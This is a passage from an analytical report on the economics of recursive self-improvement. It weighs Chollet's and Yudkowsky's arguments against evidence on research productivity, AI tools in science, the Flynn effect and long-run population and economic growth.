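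The following month Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude had written a compiler that could build the Linux operating system. The work took about two weeks and cost $20,000. The agents worked well in parallel as long as each could fix a different failing test. But building Linux was one huge task, so all 16 ran into the same error, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved the problem by having GCC, an existing compiler, translate most of the files, so that each agent could look for errors in a different part of Linux. Sixteen copies of one agent are likely to get stuck in the same place, which is less of a problem for 16 people with different training.

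In both projects, people worked out how to organize the agents, so Engelbart's activity C was still a fixed human stage. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had already begun to automate part of it. Its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, learned by trial and error in training how to divide a task among as many as 100 agents. Moonshot reported that this made the model up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, far less than a hundredfold gain, and people still designed the training. But because the model learned to manage a team through training, its developers can improve that skill in the next version and copy it to every team they run.

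## Science that improves science

Science makes better tools for doing science, on a much larger scale than any company does. In the essay that Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, Chollet called science "possibly the closest system to a recursively self-improving AI" and said that it makes only linear progress. It is a better comparison than his examples of robots and empires because it produces knowledge, which makes later research easier.

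X-rays are a good example of science that improves science. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and in 1912 Max von Laue and his colleagues found that crystals scatter them in patterns that depend on how the atoms are arranged. By 1953 these patterns had helped reveal the structure of DNA. In 1971 researchers began adding the protein structures they had worked out to a shared database, which DeepMind later used to train its AI system AlphaFold. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as many experiments.

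Mathematics can have the same effect. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a fast way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. For a million measurements, their method takes about 20 million multiplications, compared with about a trillion for the direct method. Radio astronomy and MRI both rely on the fast method. But people did the research at every stage of both examples, and 58 years passed between the discovery of X-rays and the discovery of DNA's structure.

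### Chollet's case for linear progress

Chollet first made his claim in a blog post, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The number of scientists had doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grown about tenfold in 50 years. Their computers had also improved enormously. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He argued that the first people in a field take the best discoveries, so extra scientists and better tools only make up for the growing difficulty of making new ones.

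Chollet illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same total effort available, and chose the most valuable discoveries they could make with it. On average, the first researcher collected discoveries worth a total of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline, but an exponential decline would take off the same percentage each time, and these figures fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent. Some decline was inevitable because the supply of discoveries was finite, everyone took the best ones first, and no discovery made another possible.

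His model of an AI doing AI research has a similar limit. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so its total knowledge approaches a ceiling. Chollet granted that such an AI could improve exponentially for a while if enough big discoveries remained, and he admitted that he had no data.

He later added a note pointing to some. In 2018 Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in pairs, and concluded that important breakthroughs were arriving at a near-constant rate despite the huge growth in science. But the Nobel committees give at most one prize a year in each field, so the survey could show whether the best discoveries were getting better, but not whether there were more of them.

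### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have much better data on technology. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They measured research effort as research spending divided by the average income of men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage forever. In this report's terms, those theories assume that r is 1.

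For Moore's law, research productivity is the yearly growth in the number of transistors on a chip divided by research effort. That growth held at about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. If effort in 1971 is set at 1, productivity fell from 35 percent per unit of effort to 1.9 percent, a decline of almost 7 percent a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues likewise found in the published version (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

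The 18-fold figure covers 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. Other ways of counting the industry's research give figures between 8 and 26. For Intel alone the figure is 347, mainly because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

The table shows the results for several fields.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
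|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2014 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 years |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn, research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 years |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 11 years |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (it rose) | – |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 years |
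| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 7 years |

Bloom and colleagues measured the growth in crop yields per acre, which averaged about 1.5 percent a year. For diseases, they compared the years of life saved with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. In 1985 each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. But cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research productivity in a field can rise before it falls.

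They also estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find. They assumed that research productivity is proportional to level^−β, where "level" is the technology's level. To find β, they divided the yearly fall in research productivity by the technology's yearly growth. For chips, β is 7% ÷ 35%, or 0.2, and for the whole economy it is 3.4. Since r is 1 − β, r is 0.8 for chips, the value used earlier, and −2.4 for the economy.

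The chip industry needs 15 percent more researchers to keep up the same growth rate each time the number of transistors doubles, while the whole economy needs more than ten times as many each time its productivity doubles. Each improvement in chips made the next only slightly harder, but chips improved so much that research productivity in the industry still fell very fast.

These results support sceptics of an intelligence explosion. Researchers had better tools every decade. The calculation counts spending on equipment as effort, so a microscope that is twice as good for the same price does not count as more effort. If better tools had made up for harder problems, research productivity would have held steady or risen, but it fell almost everywhere.

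But the results contradict Chollet's claim that exploding resources produce only linear progress. Chips, crop yields and the economy grew at a fairly steady percentage rate, which is exponential growth. His description fits medicine better. The number of new drugs approved each year showed very little trend, and American life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years a decade since 1950.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

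*Must-Read*, a comment from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, objects to using steady percentage growth as the standard. It puts the increase in chip density since the early 1970s at about 32 million times, and argues that it is unsurprising for the next doubling to take 25 times as many researchers as the first. On those figures, each researcher now adds more than a million times as many transistors to a chip as one did in the early 1970s.

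In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy explains why economists use percentages anyway. A cook who invents one recipe a year expands a collection of ten by 10 percent but a collection of 100 by only 1 percent, without getting any worse at cooking. Researchers, unlike this cook, get better tools as the economy grows, because the same research budget buys faster computers and better instruments. The growth theories predict that this will be just enough to keep the percentage steady. Bloom and colleagues were therefore testing how strong this loop is, and found it too weak to sustain exponential growth by itself.

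Another objection is that the study measured the wrong results. Some corn research makes the crop resist drought or need less pesticide, which may not raise yields much in a normal year. Clancy replies that this could explain the whole decline only if the share of corn research aimed at yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent, which he finds hard to believe. He also reports similar declines among companies in Germany and China, though results for Japanese industries were mixed. Machine learning fits the pattern too. According to a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, the number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold without any visible increase in the rate of progress.

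Newer data raise a more serious doubt. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out that Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from growth rather than counting them. Fort and colleagues linked American patents to census records of all private companies with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research fell among large listed companies, as earlier studies had found, but rose among all companies, as did highly cited and "breakthrough" patents per dollar.

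They also estimated how many more patents a company gets when it spends more on research. The elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48 over about four decades, so doubling research spending would have brought a company about 20 percent more patents at the beginning and 39 percent more at the end. Companies with more patents still grew faster. But growth that patents could not explain was weaker after 2002, perhaps because companies were learning less from one another's ideas.

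Chollet dismissed patent counts, arguing that they measure how many people work in a field rather than how fast it advances. That criticism is weaker against patents per dollar. If Fort and colleagues are right, the weak part of the loop comes after discovery, when other people have to learn about an idea and use it, and an AI that only produced more ideas would not fix that.

New fields may also make up for the decline of old ones. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles into 90 topics and found that individual topics typically rise and then decline, while the field as a whole keeps growing. But more articles don't necessarily mean more progress. Bloom and colleagues studied the whole economy partly to allow for new industries, and still found that research productivity fell 41-fold.

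### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Whether progress is linear also depends on how we measure it. In the CITP post that compares designing machines to playing chess, Edward Felten of Princeton noted that the best chess programs had gained rating points at a steady rate for more than 30 years, while computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. He took this as an example of exponential inputs producing linear results.

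Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that a chess rating is a logarithm. The gap between two players' ratings determines the odds that one beats the other:

odds = 10^(rating gap ÷ 400)

A player 100 Elo points ahead has 1.78 to 1 odds of winning, or a 64 percent chance if we ignore draws. If a program gains 40 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, by 26 percent a year. After 30 years, those odds are 1,000 times better.

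Felten's observation about diminishing returns still holds on this scale, because he put the growth of computing power at 60 percent a year, much faster than 26 percent. But the contrast between exponential inputs and linear results disappears. In any case, chess programs don't design their successors, so their history can't show how programs that did would improve.

Chollet's claim has the same weakness. Understanding of physics has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what linear progress in physics would mean. Even life expectancy, which does have a unit, can mislead. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving the death rate at every age would add about eight years to life expectancy. A gain of 1.8 years per decade would then require death rates to fall by about 14 percent per decade. A linear rise in life expectancy would therefore reflect an exponential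 fall in death rates.

The estimates by Bloom and colleagues also depend on the scale, but less. If the usefulness of a chip grew only as the square root of its number of transistors, it would have risen by 17.5 percent a year, so β would be 0.4 and r would be 0.6. A different positive power would give a different r, but never one above 1. Ord adds that if one measure of capability reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, though hardly anyone expects either to happen.

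A better approach is to measure how much an advance speeds up the research that follows. DNA sequencing has improved more than almost any other scientific tool. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a factor of 190,000. In that time, the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States roughly doubled. Cheap sequencing made many kinds of research possible, and some of its benefits have yet to reach patients. But companies still have to test every drug on people, and sequencing barely shortens those tests. They are a bottleneck of the kind Chollet described.

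### Why research gets harder

Chollet's explanation is that people have already made the easy discoveries. This would limit a machine researcher as well, because a law of physics can only be discovered once. Yudkowsky accepts that physics may be running short of discoveries, but argues that today's technology is still far from what physics allows. A machine might also be able to make discoveries that are hard for people, which would move the limit much further away.

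Another explanation is that each new scientist has more to learn. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that American inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. Yudkowsky replies that human brains can't copy knowledge, so every generation has to start again. Machines would largely avoid this problem, because developers can copy a trained model, and one model can learn many fields that people have to divide among specialists.

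Longer education can't explain most of the decline, however. Five more years of study would shorten a 40-year career by an eighth, while research productivity across the economy fell 41-fold. Narrow specialization may do more harm if it keeps people from seeing how ideas from different fields fit together, but nobody has measured the size of that harm.

Yudkowsky attributes the recent lack of acceleration mainly to "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", and would not expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. In a 2018 survey, American researchers with federal grants said they spent 44 percent of their research time on paperwork and other administration. But giving all of that time back would less than double the time they have for research. Institutions could do more damage by funding the wrong projects, which is harder to measure. Yet research productivity has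 also fallen in corn breeding, in chip companies, and in Germany and China, all of which have very different institutions. AI would still depend partly on human institutions, since it would need regulators to approve its drugs and laboratories to run its experiments.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, which is too optimistic if many of them are working on the same thing. If the output of ideas rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, then 18 times as many people should have produced only 4.2 times as many ideas, and the chip industry's research productivity fell 4.2-fold, not 18-fold. Machine researchers could duplicate each other's work more than people do, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, as the 16 copies of Claude did when they all tried to fix the same error.

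The case for machine researchers is therefore stronger where people spend their time learning what others already know than where the remaining discoveries are hard for everyone. Bloom and colleagues measured only the combined effect of these two causes, so they can't separate them.

### What AI tools have done for science

Scientists now use AI in much of their work, and some tools have clearly helped. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures. In a 2025 study of about two million draft papers posted online, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who began using language models went on to post between about a third and 60 percent more papers, depending on the archive. But they also found that among papers written with AI, elaborate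 writing had become a sign of a weaker paper, though it had once been a sign of a good one.

The broadest study of AI in science so far, published by Qianyue Hao and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, covered 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet research that used AI covered an almost 5 percent narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted study were 22 percent less likely to engage with one another. AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so it draws scientists towards established problems. AI may also not have caused all of the individual gains, since productive, well-funded scientists were probably quicker to adopt it.

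Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in their 2025 essay "Could AI slow science?" that the number of papers had grown exponentially for decades while progress had not sped up, so producing papers could hardly be the main bottleneck. They compared adding AI to science with adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth. If every scientist writes three times as many papers and has no more time to read, each paper gets a third of the attention. Good new ideas may then be harder to notice, and mistakes harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor had already found that a common machine-learning error, letting a model see the answers during training, affected hundreds of papers in 17 fields.

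Their argument explains how AI can raise every scientist's output without speeding up science, but nobody has shown that AI has slowed science down. Papers and citations don't measure progress, and most of the papers in these studies date from before the much stronger AI systems of 2026. The argument also depends on people doing the reading and checking. AI that could reliably judge which results are true and important would speed up that work as well as the production of new results.

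## Rising intelligence scores and schooling

People did much of the improving in every case so far, so those loops would have become stronger if people had become more able. By one measure they did, as average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 30 points over the past century. Young people also stayed in school for years longer. Both changes could reinforce themselves, since abler and better-educated people can build richer societies with better schools.

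### The Flynn effect

Intelligence has no natural unit, so an IQ score shows how someone compares with a large sample of people who took the same test. The test's makers set the sample's average at 100 and scale the results so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The average returns to 100 whenever they reset the scale. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that these resets had hidden a rise in performance in one country after another. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

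Flynn measured the rise in scores in two ways, as Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) explain in *To g or Not to g?*. One is to give the same people an old test and a new one. If they average 108 on a test from 25 years ago and 100 on the new one, people in general have gained 8 points. The other is to give the same test to successive generations. Both can mislead, because a new version may differ from the old one in more than its scale, and a different mix of people may take an unchanged test. Giangrande and colleagues applied both methods to 1,187 children in a twin study in Louisville, Kentucky, that ran from 1957 to 1999. Both methods showed gains, but comparing test versions showed larger gains on non-verbal tasks, such as puzzles, while comparing generations showed slightly larger gains on verbal ones.

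*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) provides the broadest evidence, combining 271 samples from 31 countries and covering almost four million people. Between 1909 and 2013, overall scores rose by 2.8 points per decade. Scores rose by 4.1 points per decade on reasoning tests, which need little prior knowledge, and by 2.1 on tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary. The table shows how the pace changed.

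| Reasoning tests | Points per decade | Knowledge tests | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–35 | 9.3 | 1912–37 | 2.6 |
| 1935–38 | 5.8 | 1937–48 | 0.4 |
| 1938–52 | 2.0 | 1948–62 | 3.6 |
| 1952–85 | 4.3 | 1962–87 | 3.0 |
| 1985–2013 | 2.2 | 1987–2011 | 0.4 |

The figures dipped around the Second World War, recovered, and fell again from the mid-1980s. They would rise from top to bottom if earlier gains had boosted later ones enough for the gains to accelerate. Several of the likely causes also have natural limits. For example, nutrition can't keep improving once children are well fed, and the amount of lead in their blood can't fall below zero.

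### When scores fell

Scores then fell in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a Danish study, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. Norway has some of the best records, because its army tested nearly all young men. The magazine Reason gives the average there as 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975 and 99.4 for those born in 1989.

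Some researchers suspected that scores were falling for genetic reasons: less able parents were having more children, and better food and schools had hidden the effect until their benefits ran out. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea by comparing brothers in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Brothers inherit their genes from the same parents, so younger brothers should not have worse genes on average than older ones. If genes had caused the decline, it would have appeared between families but not between brothers.

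Bratsberg and Rogeberg found that differences between brothers accounted for both the rise and the fall. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that a simple comparison had shown a much smaller decline between brothers than between families. The two declines matched only after the researchers allowed for how a high scorer's brothers tend to score closer to the average, for changes in how families raised older and younger sons, and for missing scores in the later years. These corrections are reasonable, and they make genes a very unlikely cause. The study does not show which change in Norwegian life was responsible.

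Scores may have declined partly because the test is old. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a test company's summary of a 2025 Norwegian study, notes that the army has used the same questions since 1957. Scores for abstract patterns have held steady for a generation, while vocabulary and arithmetic scores have fallen since 1993. The researchers think that some of the words have gone out of date and that schools now teach less calculation by hand. If so, we can't conclude from the scores that men who took the test in 1993 were more intelligent than their fathers or their sons.

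Old vocabulary can't explain every decline. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that German secondary-school students lost about five points in reasoning with figures between 2012 and 2022. Older Europeans, though, have mostly improved. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes a 2026 study of more than 128,000 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries. From 2005 to 2022, scores for naming as many animals as possible in a minute rose by about 4 points per decade, while scores for basic arithmetic rose by less than 1. The gains shrank considerably when the researchers allowed for age and schooling.

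### What a year of school adds

Able children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling exaggerates the effect of schooling on intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined three kinds of study designed to avoid this problem, with more than 600,000 participants.

Studies that compare adults who had similar scores when they were young find a gain of 1.2 points for each extra year of education. Studies of reforms that kept children in school longer find 2.1 points. In the 1960s, for example, Norwegian districts added two compulsory years at different times, and each extra year raised scores on later army tests by about 3.7 points. Studies that compare children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school find 5.2 points. But those studies test children at around age ten, and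 Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood.

The economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee estimate that the world's adults averaged about three years of schooling in 1950 and nearly eight in 2010. In the United States, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that people born in 1951 spent about six years longer in education than people born in 1876. If each extra year adds 1.2 to 2.1 points, six years would add about 7 to 13 points. At the worldwide average of 2.8 points per decade, scores would have risen 21 points over those 75 years, so schooling might account for between a third and three-fifths of the rise. This assumes that the sixth extra year helps as much as the first, which nobody has tested properly.

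Pietschnig and Voracek mention a proposed loop in which education makes a country more intelligent and more prosperous, and prosperity pays for more education. More years of school can't drive such a loop for long, because every year in school delays the start of a career. Years of schooling rose much more slowly among Americans born after 1951 than among earlier generations.

### A gain that multiplies

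Flynn's discovery was hard to reconcile with studies of twins and other relatives, which suggested that genes account for about three-quarters of the differences in IQ between adults, leaving little for upbringing and surroundings to explain. Yet scores had risen 9 to 20 points in a generation, far too fast for genes to be the cause. By the usual calculation, surroundings could explain the rise only if the average person now had surroundings that one person in a thousand had enjoyed a generation earlier.

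Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, proposed that ability and surroundings feed back on each other. William Dickens, an economist, devised the model, which they illustrate with basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, enjoys the game more and practises more. She then makes the school team and gets a coach. Her small genetic advantage has become a large difference in skill, and twin studies count the effects of the practice and coaching as genetic too.

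A change that affects everyone can start a similar process. When television made basketball popular, more people played and the average player improved. A few learned to shoot with either hand, others had to copy them to keep up, and the average rose again. Flynn and Dickens call this the social multiplier. They suggest that the same thing happened to abstract thinking as jobs, hobbies and conversation became more demanding.

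The arithmetic is simple. If each round of feedback returns a fraction g of the last gain, and g is below 1, then a first push of one point leads to a total gain of:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

With g at 0.6, successive gains of 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and so on add up to 2.5 points. Better schools and food that directly raised scores by 8 points would eventually raise them by 20, and then scores would level off. With g at 0.9, the total would be ten times the first gain. With g at exactly 1, every round would add as much as the one before and scores would rise forever, and with g above 1, each round would add more than the one before.

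A nuclear reactor works in a similar way. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, and after each pull the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. When they pulled the rod out another 12 inches, each neutron led to about 1.0006 new neutrons on average. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

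Intelligence scores behaved more like the reactor before that last pull. A single push would have produced smaller and smaller gains, so a rise that lasted a century must have needed new pushes. With g at 0.6, these would have added 12 of the 30 points directly, and feedback would have added the other 18. The multiplier can also make scores fall, because the direction depends on what sets the process off, as Dickens (2009) explains in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*. At the same g, a harmful change that directly lowered Norwegians' scores by little more than one point would account for their whole decline of about three.

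Nobody knows the value of g. Pietschnig and Voracek thought that most of their results fitted the theory, but noted that nobody had tested it directly. The schooling figures allow a rough check. Studies that compare individuals largely miss the social multiplier, because one person's extra year of school hardly changes the average. If six more years directly added 7 to 12 points and g were 0.6, schooling alone would have raised scores by 18 to 31 points. Better food and health would then explain little or none of the 21-point rise. So either g is lower than 0.6 or the later years of school add less than the earlier ones.

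### Higher scores, slower research

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion could make a strong argument from these trends. Intelligence scores and schooling rose for most of the twentieth century, yet research productivity fell. The fall may be larger than the usual figures suggest, because they count researchers without allowing for any rise in their ability. If people did become much more intelligent, the extra intelligence was not enough to make up for harder problems.

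But taking the scores at face value leads to absurd conclusions. After a rise of 30 points, the average person of 1909 would score about 70 by today's standards, around the usual threshold for intellectual disability. By the standards of 1909, the share of people scoring above 145 would have risen from about one in 740 to one in six. Some psychologists have pointed to younger chess champions and growing numbers of patents as signs that people really are more intelligent, but nobody has observed a hundredfold increase in geniuses.

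Researchers probably gained less than the average person. They mostly come from the top of the score range, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that gains in Denmark were largest near the bottom. Dickens reports the same for Norway. Research also employs many more people than it used to. If a profession that once took the top 0.1 percent of scorers now takes the top 1 percent, its entry threshold has fallen by about 11 points.

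The gains may not be in general ability either. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what these tests have in common general ability. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains on the tests they considered closest to general ability. But they counted knowledge tests as closest and reasoning tests as furthest, whereas Flynn and Dickens wrote that scores had risen most on tests "often called the best measures of intelligence". The result therefore depends partly on how researchers classify the tests.

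Giangrande and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating general ability from 11 tests together. They found that scores had risen more on the non-verbal tests, and less on the verbal tests, than a gain in general ability would predict. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened. Most likely, people got better at the particular kinds of thinking that their schools and jobs demanded. Practice in abstract reasoning should still have helped scientists somewhat, so the sceptic's argument has some force, but it provides little evidence about machines that improve at everything at once.

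### What very intelligent people achieve

Chollet argues that people's circumstances limit how well they solve problems. If the brain set the limit, he says, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems no one else could and would take over the world, which they don't. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, for example, would have had no writing and probably a vocabulary of fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet expects an AI with a superhuman brain to be limited by its circumstances too.

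There is some evidence for his view. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following more than 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whose scores were too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics. High scores still help, even if they don't guarantee great discoveries. A later study followed 320 Americans who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By the age of 38, more than 40 percent had doctorates, compared with about 2 percent of all Americans.

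Chollet's claim that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional power" is hard to test. An IQ is a position in a ranking, so someone with an IQ of 160 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 80. Nobody can therefore say how much power would be proportional.

Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replies that people differ too little to show what a better mind could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. Evolution also keeps human brains similar. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Any complex ability must therefore rest on genes that nearly everyone has. Yudkowsky asks why the same argument would not prove that people could never reach the Moon,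 since even the cleverest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. No person could have done that alone, so the limits of human ability did not show what the program could do.

This defeats Chollet's inference from human geniuses to machines, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine could keep improving itself. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. The comparison with chimpanzees also partly supports Chollet, because people reached the Moon with the help of language and knowledge built up over thousands of years. A person raised alone in a forest would not have got much further than a chimpanzee.

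### Starting again from birth

Education can also feed back from parents to children. If parents benefit from better schools and then give their own children a better start, each turn of the loop takes 25 years or more, so a century covers about four generations. Suppose each generation passes on 0.8 of its gain to the next. By the fourth generation, the total gain would be about three times the first. If each passed on 1.2 times its gain, the total would be 5.4 times the first. The total would eventually level off in the first case and grow ever faster in the second, but four generations are too few to tell the two apart while schools, diets and the tests themselves keep changing. The social multiplier could work faster, since adults respond to their colleagues and friends within a few years.

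Each generation also has to learn everything again, and nobody has used higher intelligence to redesign the brain. Yudkowsky points out that people gained enormously from farming, science and computers, but could not use any of those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better basic methods of thinking. Schools change what a brain learns, and good food and health help it to develop fully, but its design stays the same. The Flynn effect shows how much test scores could rise in a century with that design. Because no human generation has been able to change the design, the effect can't show whether a mind that could change its own would have a g above or below 1.

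## The world economy, whose growth did accelerate

Although no generation has been able to redesign the human brain, most have added more people, and there are about 2,000 times as many today as in 10,000 BC. For most of that time, both the population and the world economy grew faster and faster. The world economy includes all the other loops in which tools help to build better tools, so it is the most important test of step 2 of the argument from precedent, that none of these loops has exploded.

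### A million years of growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used estimates of world population going back a million years. The table shows the average doubling times these estimates imply. The last row uses a United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion people in 2026.

| Period | Population at the start | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 125,000 | 200,000 years |
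| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 million | 1,850 years |
| AD 1–1500 | 170 million | 1,100 years |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 120 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.6 billion | 80 years |
| 1950–1990 | 2.5 billion | 37 years |
| 1990–2026 | 5.3 billion | 56 years |

If growth had been exponential, every row would show the same doubling time. Instead it fell more than 5,000-fold before it began to rise.

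Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so economists estimate early output mainly from population. For 10,000 BC, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), multiplies 4 million people by $400 each a year to get a world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. Output reached $741 billion in 1820 and $74 trillion in 2019. On average it doubled every 1,300 years before 1820 and every 30 years afterward.

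Yudkowsky used this record against Chollet in his reply for MIRI. He added that people often get past bottlenecks. For example, the world did not run out of wheat in 1200. The record refutes Chollet, and it also contradicts step 2, because the growth rate rose for thousands of years.

The rise may not have been smooth, however. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as three long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. World output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming. Under industry it would eventually double every six years, though around 2000 it was doubling about every 15 because the transition was still under way. Growth in each period is more than a hundred times faster than in the one before.

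### More people have more ideas

Kremer's explanation for the acceleration begins with the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Every farmer can use the idea of a plough, even though only one can use a particular plough at a time. An invention therefore costs no more to make when a billion people will benefit from it than when a thousand will.

Kremer assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. Better technology also produces more food from the same land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that people respond by having more surviving children, until there are so many mouths to feed that income per person is back where it started. If land accounts for a third of production, each 1 percent improvement in technology eventually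 supports about 3 percent more people. Population growth therefore keeps pace with technology, and technology grows faster when there are more people:

growth rate of population = c × population

The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population, or c × population², so the returns exponent r is 2.

Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a population of 1 billion is growing by 1 percent a year, so that c is 0.01 per billion people. A larger population adds more people each year, but each added person lowers 1 ÷ population by less. The two effects cancel, so 1 ÷ population, counted in billions, always falls by 0.01 a year. It starts at 1 and reaches 0.5 after 50 years (2 billion people), 0.25 after 75 years (4 billion) and 0.125 after 87.5 years (8 billion). Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and after 100 years 1 ÷ population reaches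 zero, which means that the population is infinite.

Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of history. Each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point of extra growth per year. If that relationship continued from 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, the population would become infinite in about 2026.

Because correlation does not prove causation, Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. The model predicts that larger regions, which could support more people, would develop faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania was about as densely populated as Australia despite having better land,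 and its people had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance that the four inhabited regions would rank in order of size would be 1 in 24.

This is decent evidence, but four regions is a very small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which had a small fraction of China's population. Kremer answers that ideas spread between connected countries, so the model applies to the world as a whole.

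In Kremer's model, better technology fed a growing number of inventors, so their growth was part of the loop rather than an outside input. The model therefore describes self-sustaining acceleration with people in the loop throughout. It suggests that the loop could accelerate as long as it could produce more people, even though they never thought any faster. If so, proponents of an intelligence explosion are only half right when they say, as they often do, that earlier loops did not run away because people think at a fixed speed.

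### Friday, 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had noticed the same pattern much earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

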